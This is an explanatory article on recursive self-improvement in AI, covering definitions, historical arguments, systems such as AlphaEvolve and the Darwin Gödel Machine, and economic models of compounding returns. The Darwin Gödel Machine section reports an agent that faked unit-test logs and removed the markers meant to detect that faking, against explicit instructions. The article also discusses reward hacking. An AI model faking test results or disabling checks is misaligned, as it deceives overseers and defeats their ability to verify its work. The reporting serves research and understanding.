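# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it would require, and how experts and risk tables have rated it

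## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which an AI system produces a better AI system, and the better system then uses its greater ability to produce one that is better still. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s. For decades it occupied mainly philosophers and a few theorists, and in 2026 it became a business topic. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, traces the phrase's sudden spread on social media to a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on how much of the company's code Claude now writes. (AGI, the older slogan in that title, stands for artificial general intelligence.)

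### How developers build a model

A modern language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Researchers developing a model start with ideas, such as a different mix of training data or a change in how the model learns from its errors. They write code for each idea, test it on small models, and discard most ideas after seeing the results. The ideas they keep go into a large training run, in which thousands of chips automatically adjust the weights over weeks or months. Further training on examples and rewards, called post-training, turns the raw predictor into a model that follows instructions. Testers then measure what the finished model can do.

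Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the report that set off the discussion, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the machines and monitoring the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea.

Compute is the computing power available for experiments, training and running models, and developers get more of it by buying chips and electricity. Software progress is the gain from better methods with compute held fixed. For example, a new training method might let a laboratory reach last year's test scores with half the chips. RSI applies to software first, because an AI system can rewrite a training program in an afternoon, while building a chip factory takes far longer.

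### Assisted, automated and recursive improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires that an AI system produce the improvements and that each improvement increase the ability to make the next one. Several ordinary practices are also called RSI but meet only part of this definition.

When a chatbot rereads its draft and fixes a mistake, it improves one answer, but its weights don't change, so the next user gets the same model. Training a model on text it generated does change its weights. But people designed the training recipe, and the model gets better at whatever the recipe rewards, such as school mathematics, which doesn't have to include designing better recipes. When an engineer uses an AI tool to write training code faster, the tool helps build a better successor, but the engineer still decides what that successor will be. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points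 out that researchers have used each generation of models in this supporting role for years (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026).

The engineer's case is assisted improvement, in which people do the research and AI makes them quicker. In AI research automation, AI systems do the research and engineering themselves, with or without a person directing them. Neither has to be recursive, because recursion depends on whether each gain helps produce the next, not on how much of the work AI does. A laboratory staffed entirely by AI agents could release a cheaper model every year without any model being better at AI research than the last. Its work would be fully automated, but its gains wouldn't compound. A laboratory staffed by people can have some recursion if each model makes them better at building the next.

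### A grid for sorting the cases

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes.

One way to classify self-improving systems is by what they improve. A system may improve its behaviour in deployment, which includes both a single answer and its scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It may improve its weights through training. It may improve its evaluator, which supplies the improvement signal (the test, score or proof the system uses to decide that a change has made it better). Or it may improve the research process itself, by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and discovering algorithms.

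The other axis is how much of the loop runs without people. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the signal arrives automatically, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

Four systems from the survey fit these definitions roughly as follows.

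| System | What it does | What improves | How far the loop runs alone | Where the gain goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Writes, criticises and rewrites a draft | One answer, in deployment | Closed | Vanishes when the task ends |
| STaR | Generates worked solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer, trains on them, repeats | The weights, in training | Human on the loop | Stays in the model |
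| AlphaEvolve | Proposes programs, scores them automatically, develops the best | The research process | Human on the loop | Enters Google's AI infrastructure |
| A-Evolve-Training | Runs the post-training of another model | The research process | Closed, within a goal that people set | Stays in the trained model |

Self-Refine has a closed loop but is the least ambitious of the four systems, so a closed loop alone is a poor guide to how much is at stake. Self-Refine's method is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Huang and others that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

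AlphaEvolve comes closer to recursion, although people still supervise it. Google has used some of its best programs in the systems it develops AI with, to speed up matrix multiplication (the core arithmetic of training), improve scheduling in data centres and simplify circuits in chips. AI output therefore makes later AI development modestly cheaper.

A-Evolve-Training is the most autonomous case. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe of a model with 30 billion weights, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the top human entry had 0.87. Midway, the system detected that its internal test score was rising while the external result was not, and it began to count high scores on the internal test against a candidate. But people had set the objective and the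 range of changes it could make. The process would be recursive only if the resulting model ran the next campaign better than the system that trained it.

The grid has no place to record that last condition. Chen and colleagues concede that a single system that improved its answers, then its evaluator, then its research method would appear as three unconnected entries. Yet "recursive" refers to just such a sequence, in which each step makes the next one easier. The grid is therefore useful for ruling out cases such as Self-Refine, which is plainly not RSI, but it cannot by itself establish that a system qualifies.

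The survey also distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended RSI, which changes both the system and the criteria for improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind, with a human on the loop. This finding describes only published research, and the survey acknowledges that outsiders see the largest laboratories' practice only through what those laboratories choose to publish.

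### Good's argument

The claim that such a sequence could run away comes from the mathematician Irving John Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip people, and Good described the mechanism in 1959, according to the timeline that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled. The well-known version is that of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Laid out in steps, it runs:

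1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He didn't guess how later machines would work, because other machines would design them.

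Step 4 does not follow directly from step 3, because a machine can design better than people do without designing anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that a machine more intelligent than people can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, it is no more intelligent than that best machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. By similar reasoning, so can its successor.

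Chalmers's argument depends on every machine in turn doing what it is capable of. That is a big assumption, because a machine might lack the chips for the experiments, or people might stop it. Even if the assumption holds, it follows only that each machine is better than the last. The improvements could shrink at every step, and the series might then level off not far above where it began.

Chalmers also gave the argument as three premises. There will be AI of at least average human level; then AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent person; then AI++, as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds "absent defeaters", meaning unless something gets in the way. Prinz (2012) describes the support for the last premise as a simple induction: given intelligence of degree *n*, expect degree *n* + 1 eventually, for any *n*. The size of the steps matters most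 here, because endless small steps need not add up to the distance between a mouse and a person. (Whether they would depends on how much each gain helps research, which economists have since tried to estimate.)

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), complained that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. The published paper does define them, but part of the complaint still holds. "More intelligent" has to mean the same thing at every step, and the argument depends on a rather specific ability, designing machines.

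### From seed AI to the automated laboratory

Good described machines designing other machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later proposed "seed AI", a program that could grow by rewriting its own architecture. In a sceptical blog post titled *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the software consultant Heusser (2026) identifies what may be the first use of that full phrase in Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper from about 2002. A related idea is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its code once it has proved the rewrite useful.

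Large language models fit that picture badly. A model can't read through its weights and tidy them up as it could with source code. An AI system can edit its scaffold and, with enough chips, the code and data of a training run, but the training run produces a separate model. The "self" has therefore come to mean a whole laboratory in which AI does the research, rather than one program. Anthropic describes this change in stages. At first its staff wrote all the code. Then they copied in snippets from chatbots, and later agents edited entire files. In mid-2026 agents took on hours of work and delegated parts of it to other agents. The final stage, "closing the loop", in which agents build and train models themselves, has no date.

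Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" in the phrase is, and Heusser accuses the AI companies of subtly changing the definition. The meaning has changed from the one used for seed AI, but it is much closer to Good's, since his argument was about designers and successors from the start.

### Competing definitions in 2026

Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June that it had not reached that point. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an explainer from the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) likewise uses the term only for a model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

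Others use the term much more broadly. In July, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper about how AI may speed up AI research and development. People could take part in that work throughout. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is concerned with systems that can modify their own behaviour, which an agent that edits its own instructions already does.

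The survey's definition of open-ended RSI is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's definition of full RSI. Suppose a model built its successor with no human help, but against a fixed set of outside tests. This would be full RSI under Anthropic's definition but only bounded self-refinement under the survey's.

The meaning can shift within a single article. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (June 2026) reports that the feedback loop "is already running at Anthropic" but that the fully autonomous version does not exist. The South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?* (August 2026) reports the complaint that companies present ordinary coding automation as RSI. It also describes a borderline case in which OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6 Sol in the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, with people still involved.

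In *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, November 2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for laying more railways. It is strong when a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, which has never happened as far as anyone knows.

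Ball applies the distinction to a METR study of Anthropic. The study found that by October 2026 the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. He takes this as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion, because he suspects that people did most of the specifying. Ball works at OpenAI, so he has some interest in that conclusion, but this doesn't affect the distinction itself.

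Two careful people could agree on every number in the METR result and still rate the current level of RSI differently, as "large and growing" if they mean weak recursion or "close to nil" if they mean strong recursion. The impact rating also depends on the definition, because the fear of losing control over AI is mainly about strong recursion. Weak recursion is how technologies have usually improved, although Ball grants that in AI it could bring a faster rise in capabilities than any so far, and greater risks with it. If a table rates the impact of strong recursion but the current level of weak recursion, it will appear to show a catastrophe already under way. A reader who takes a "low current level" rating, correct for strong recursion, to apply to weak recursion will overlook an acceleration that METR has probably already measured.

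## What would an AI system have to do to build its successor?

Strong recursion, in Ball's sense, requires an AI system to plan and carry out all the work that turns one model into the next. That work has roughly seven steps, and AI systems are much better at some than at others. For example, suppose a laboratory suspects that its training data contains too many near-copies of the same web pages, and that removing them would produce a better model.

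### From a question to a finished model

Someone first has to choose which research question to pursue. A laboratory has far more ideas than chips to test them on, so researchers have to guess which ones will work. This is hard to automate because no test can score a question when it is asked. The answer may come months later, or never if the laboratory drops the idea. Chen and colleagues identify direction-setting as the bottleneck that keeps people involved. Part of it is a checking problem, since a system that could check ideas with fewer resources could try more of them. The other part is deciding which ideas deserve checking, and better checking doesn't help with that. Producing ideas that merely sound good seems to be easier. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found language models' ideas more novel than those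 of human experts, though the advantage narrowed once people carried the ideas out.

The system would next have to design an experiment. The laboratory might train two small models, one on text with the duplicates and one on text without them. The system would need to foresee how the result could mislead. Removing duplicates leaves less text, for example, so a difference between the models could come from the amount of data rather than its quality. The harder problem is that experiments use small models to limit cost, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

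Writing the code is the step that AI systems do best. Developers can check within minutes whether a program runs and passes automated tests, so they can train models on enormous numbers of checked attempts. Code that runs perfectly but tests something slightly different from what the designer intended remains a problem. Srikanth and colleagues mention this "implementation drift" as one of the recurring failures of automated research.

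Running the experiment means launching the job, noticing when it stalls, restarting it and stopping hopeless runs early, which takes attention more than insight. A-Evolve-Training, the system that ran another model's post-training, did this for several weeks. A badly configured training run can waste a week of chip time, compared with minutes for a bug in a short program, so a system has far fewer attempts to learn from.

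Then someone has to judge the result. If the model without duplicates scores one point higher, a good judge would ask for repeat runs before believing it, because training involves randomness and two runs of identical code can differ by more than a point. Automated researchers tend to declare success too early. A real improvement can also be in the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, with nine language models and seven language pairs, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently.

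The large training run combines many such findings, and no laboratory can repeat it ten times to average out the noise. Whoever approves it has to decide whether to spend a huge sum on the basis of incomplete evidence, and an AI system would have few such decisions to learn from. People may also want to keep making this decision themselves, even if an AI system could do it.

Finally, testers have to find out what the new model can do, including things nobody intended, and whether it is safe to release. If test questions have leaked into the training data, its scores will overstate its ability. Where the model is better than its testers, they may struggle to tell an excellent answer from a plausible mistake. This difficulty remains if an AI does the testing. The old model would be grading a model stronger than itself, and if the new model checks its own work, a flaw in the model may also be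 a flaw in the check.

### What the loop needs in order to continue

Completing these steps once would produce one successor. To repeat the process, a system also needs compute and data, permission to act, gains that improve its ability to do research, and a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement.

Compute determines how many experiments the system can run and may limit how far research can accelerate. Even small loops need a lot of compute. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent edit its own scaffold, and one run took about two weeks. They left retraining the underlying model for future work because it would have needed far more compute and made the experiment much more complicated. The system also needs data that includes practice problems with checkable answers.

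An AI system would need permission to use accounts, spend money up to a set limit, access the network and replace the old version with the new one. Without permission, it could design an excellent training run but have no way to launch it. People grant permission and can withdraw it, so this requirement depends more on the laboratory than on the system's ability. Zhang and colleagues kept their agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with strict time limits and restricted network access.

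An AI system would also have to accumulate knowledge of how to do research. Chen and colleagues borrow the term "scientific amnesia" for systems that don't, even though their behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next.

The improvement signal is the hardest requirement. A laboratory can buy chips and grant permission, and it can select for research ability if it can measure it. But the true measure of whether a change made a system better at research is the research the system goes on to do, which takes months to appear and is affected by many other things. Working systems therefore rely on a substitute score that is available within minutes or hours.

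Chen and colleagues rank these stand-ins, with formal verifiers, such as programs that check a mathematical proof line by line, at the top and a system's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the signal is stronger. Training on self-generated answers works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but works less well where no program can.

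### The Gödel machine: proof as the signal

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described his design for a machine that would accept only the top of that ranking. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 formulas refer to themselves.

The machine begins with a program *p* that contains a set of axioms. These describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever the machine knows about its environment, and a utility function *u*, which defines success (typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life). One part of *p* works on ordinary problems. Another part, the proof searcher, goes systematically through possible rewrites *p′* and possible proofs, looking for a theorem of this form:

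E[*u* | switch to *p′* now] > E[*u* | keep running *p*]

Here E stands for the expected value. Once the searcher has proved such a theorem, the machine rewrites itself, and it can change any part of its code. In a later essay on the history of AI, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be optimal.

The right-hand side of the inequality represents continuing to run *p*, which includes searching for other rewrites, so the theorem establishes that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the machine can't make a small improvement that prevents a larger one.

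The guarantee depends on the axioms. If the utility function leaves out something the designers care about, the machine can correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The machine also has to skip improvements whose value it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove.

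Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The practical obstacle is proving that a change will help. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help in one setup but interfere with the agent's work in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how a new tool will affect a language model's behavior, so a machine that required a proof before adding a tool would probably never add any.

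Modern systems test a change instead of proving that it will help. They run the altered version on a set of tasks and keep it if the score looks promising. This makes self-improvement feasible, but a score is much weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only the tasks in the test, while a proof covers every situation the axioms describe. A useless change can score well by luck. A system can also raise its score without getting better at what the test is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

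### AlphaEvolve and Google's training code

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for developing programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), avoids some of this trouble by taking on only problems whose solutions a program can score. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and asks a language model for an edit. It runs the edited program, scores it and stores it for later rounds. New programs go through small tests first to weed out faulty ones, because a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing.

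AlphaEvolve's clearest contribution to AI development was to speed up a kernel, a small program that a chip runs over and over. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. It cuts a large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the tiles, using the kernel's running time on real chips to compare candidates. The rule only divides up the work, so it couldn't change the mathematical operation being computed. The researchers ran the search on half of the matrix shapes they had collected and tested the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

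The difference between those two percentages shows why such gains are limited. If the kernel takes up a share *f* of training time, running it 1.23 times as fast saves *f* × (1 − 1/1.23) of the total, or about 0.19*f*. A 1% saving means *f* is about 5%, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of training time. To save more, AlphaEvolve needs new targets, which people choose.

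AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources across Google's data centres. It also sped up FlashAttention, a routine at the core of many language models, by 32% for a model in large-scale use, and human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for all possible inputs. On one of Google's AI chips, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Chip designers validated the change, although software used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

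During these searches, the Gemini models, the evaluation functions and the basic search loop stayed fixed, although the system could evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts. The searches improved the infrastructure for training and running later models. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback loop for improving the next AlphaEvolve takes months. To tighten the loop, they propose training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve achieves. This could in turn improve AlphaEvolve, which works better with a stronger language model, but the white paper reports no result for it. Google has since moved AlphaEvolve from pilot to production use, including work on its next generation of chips, according to a summary on daily.dev, but wider use alone doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's work is producing better versions of AlphaEvolve.

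AlphaEvolve also saves less human labour than its search times suggest. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning the kernel took several months by hand and takes days with AlphaEvolve. (Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the manual work took weeks.) But someone still has to turn the goal into a score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which covers how mathematicians and other experts worked with AlphaEvolve, describes many months spent finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it towards valid solutions.

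### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves other programs. Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that instead searches for improvements to its own code.

The program starts from a single coding agent, a language model with a simple scaffold and two tools, one for typing commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then takes a coding test, starting with ten tasks and going on to more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent. The idea, borrowed from evolution,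 is that a poor agent may contain something a later agent can build on.

The experiment depends on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself, because changing its own scaffold is a coding task.

The main test was SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix reported problems in real Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones an engineer might make: viewing a file by lines, replacing one passage instead of a whole file, making several attempts and choosing the best, and keeping notes on what had already failed.

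Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the system with parts removed to find out where the gains came from. The Polyglot scores here are from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the starting agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset | New agents still able to edit code (SWE-bench runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
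| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The second row matters most for recursion because its improved agents never edit anything. The SWE-bench score still climbs from 20% to 39%, so 19 of the 30 points gained, nearly two-thirds, needed no recursion. Self-editing added the other 11 points, and the last column suggests this was because improved agents broke their offspring less often. That is fairly direct evidence that the agents also got better at making further improvements. The Polyglot result is harder to interpret because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the editing, while the score measured the performance of a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini.

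The features the system found sometimes helped other models. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best discovered agent scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, when either Claude model replaced o3-mini, the best discovered agent beat the starting agent by little more than one point. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot result gives that claim very little support.

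The language model's weights, the tests, and the rules for managing the archive and picking parents stayed fixed throughout the experiment. Other systems loosen some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants instead of the agent's own score. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent go further and let the system edit the procedure that makes the modifications. These systems still need a way to judge whether a change helped that is independent of the change itself.

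The version with a fixed editor soon slowed down, while the full system kept finding better agents, twice by building on agents that had scored below their parents. The run lasted only 80 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would have kept improving. They expect the frozen model to limit what a better scaffold can achieve. The final agent matched the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but fell short of the best proprietary ones.

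The experiment also showed how the signal can go wrong. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that an agent sometimes claimed to have run unit tests (small checks of whether code works) when it hadn't. It wrote a fake log in which the tests had passed. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, and the agent later treated its changes as tested.

The researchers tried to use the system itself to fix this. They scored honest tool use, using special markers in the text to detect fakes, and asked the system to raise the score. Many of its solutions reduced the faking. But in some cases it removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone, and one such solution got a perfect score. Sakana AI caught it because the archive records every change, so a person could read what the system had done.

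### Agents that improve research agents

Coding tests are only a rough proxy for research ability. In September 2026, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, which develops a research agent called AIDE, published an attempt to measure research ability more directly.

The AIDE² system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a program, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. Its tasks include training machine-learning models, solving competition-style optimisation problems and improving the scaffolds of other agents. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and tests the new version on those tasks. The research agent can see a public score as it works, but its grade comes from hidden data, which makes it harder to do well by exploiting the public score. The fixed budget means an agent can't improve its grade just by spending more.

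In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's production agent, which took two years of human work. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The new agent divides its effort among several strategies instead of always refining its current best solution, and it works from short summaries, whereas the old agent reread its full history.

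The models stayed fixed, with Gemini 3 Flash doing the research and Claude Opus 4.7 driving the rewrites. More importantly, the human-built production agent ran the outer loop for all eight days, and the improved research agents did none of the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next. On the definition used here, the process shows cumulative improvement and would be recursive only if the improved agent took over the rewriting.

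Outside the tasks that guided the search, the results are better than one might expect. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest optimisation) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code, % improvement) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
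| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting gain) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The weather result stands out because nothing like it appeared in the search. But most of the gains had arrived by step 47. Between then and step 85, ALE-Bench improved noticeably while the other three barely moved. The accepted rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, didn't come any faster over time. This record shows no sign of acceleration, though eight days is too short to establish a ceiling.

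Reward hacking also fell, although nobody had asked the system to reduce it. Srikanth and colleagues tested this on 38 cases in which agents sped up small chip programs, then checked whether the speed-up survived in a real training run. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, a drop of about nine cases, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. They couldn't tell which rewrites caused the drop.

The final agent also contained a patch for one task's hidden scoring script, which had been failing every test case if a single one crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch also means that the agent's code could affect its own grading, and some of the rise in the grade may come from the repair. The gains on the four outside tests don't depend on the repair.

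Srikanth and colleagues put an improved agent in charge of the rewriting in what they call the ignition test. They started with the agent from step 47 and had either that agent or the human-built one run the outer loop to improve it further, with three runs of 50 steps for each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent reached its final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, which would be a real advantage if it held up. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the results varied a lot. A firm answer would take more runs and a full outside test of every final agent, which they judged too expensive.

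## When would the gains compound?

Srikanth and colleagues would have shown a working loop if the improved agent in the ignition test had clearly beaten the human-built one. But the gains from a working loop can still shrink with each round. Suppose an AI-made improvement raises a laboratory's research output by 10%, the extra research leads to another improvement worth 5%, and that one leads to another worth 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, they add up to only about 20%. If each gain instead led to a slightly larger one, the total would keep growing until something stopped it.

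Feedback loops outside AI usually reach a limit. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of smartphones, whose sales and abilities grew explosively from 2010 until the market was saturated around 2015. An invasive species likewise spreads until it fills the available territory.

The main obstacle to compounding gains in AI research is that the easiest improvements get made first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two that laboratories have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Each can be discovered only once, and the next discovery will probably take more work. The gains would compound if better AI added research effort faster than the remaining discoveries got harder.

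### The returns to research

Economists usually describe this contest with a formula adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 work on economic growth. Let *A* be the level of software, so that *A* doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work. Let *R* be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. λ is usually lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With effort held constant, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β.

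As long as people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Now suppose that AI does all of it and the number of chips stays fixed. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If r equals 1, software grows exponentially at a steady rate. If r is below 1, growth slows down, even though AI is doing all the research and every improvement feeds back into it.

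Researchers can estimate r from the past, when people did the work. If software improved at a steady rate *g*_A while research effort grew at a steady rate *g*_R, the boost from extra effort, λ*g*_R, must have exactly cancelled the growing difficulty, β*g*_A. So *g*_A/*g*_R = λ/β = r, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

### Ten doublings at two values of r

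Under full automation, the formula implies that each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, or 2^(1/r − 1) times as long when λ = 1. Suppose the first doubling takes eight months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2.8 months | 50 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 8 months | 80 months |
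| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 116 months | 428 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. They take just over four years at r = 1.2 and nearly 36 years at r = 0.7, where the tenth doubling alone takes almost ten years. Progress continues at r = 0.7, but too slowly to be called an explosion.

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take only 73 months, or about six years. Software can't become infinitely good, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must fail before then. In practice, it matters whether that happens after two doublings or after thirty.

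### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. His best example is science, whose discoveries give scientists better instruments, mathematics and computers. The resources going into science have grown exponentially, yet progress has been roughly linear, in his view, because new bottlenecks appear as fast as new resources. He also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A brain achieves little without a body, a culture and the knowledge of other people, so improving the brain alone soon stops helping.

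Yudkowsky answered the second argument by noting that people do better than chimpanzees in an enormous range of surroundings, including many for which neither species evolved. He concluded that some minds are more capable in general. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much a mind far beyond the human level could achieve with the same laboratory.

The argument from science is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. If steady progress needs exponentially growing effort, then β in the formula is above zero, but an explosion only requires β to be below λ. The evidence from other industries has the same gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that fields from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. These findings also show that β is positive, but not whether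 it is below λ.

Breakthroughs in a science such as physics also do little to increase the number of researchers, whereas a breakthrough that doubled AI efficiency would double the number of automated researchers that the same chips could run. But neither reply answers Chollet's point about bottlenecks, which the formula leaves out by assuming that research needs only AI labour.

### Published estimates of r

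*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed attempt to estimate r for a laboratory with no human researchers. Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, that the efficiency of training image-recognition models doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the researcher population. They then made five adjustments to that figure.

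| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get bigger machines with untried methods to discover | 1.7 |
| Returns will probably get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

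Most of these adjustments are guesses. For the first, Davidson and Houlden chose to multiply by 2, a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. The upward adjustments nearly triple the figure and the downward ones more than cancel that increase, so a modest change to any one of them would move the result across 1. They therefore give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Their probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate is the share of this range above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

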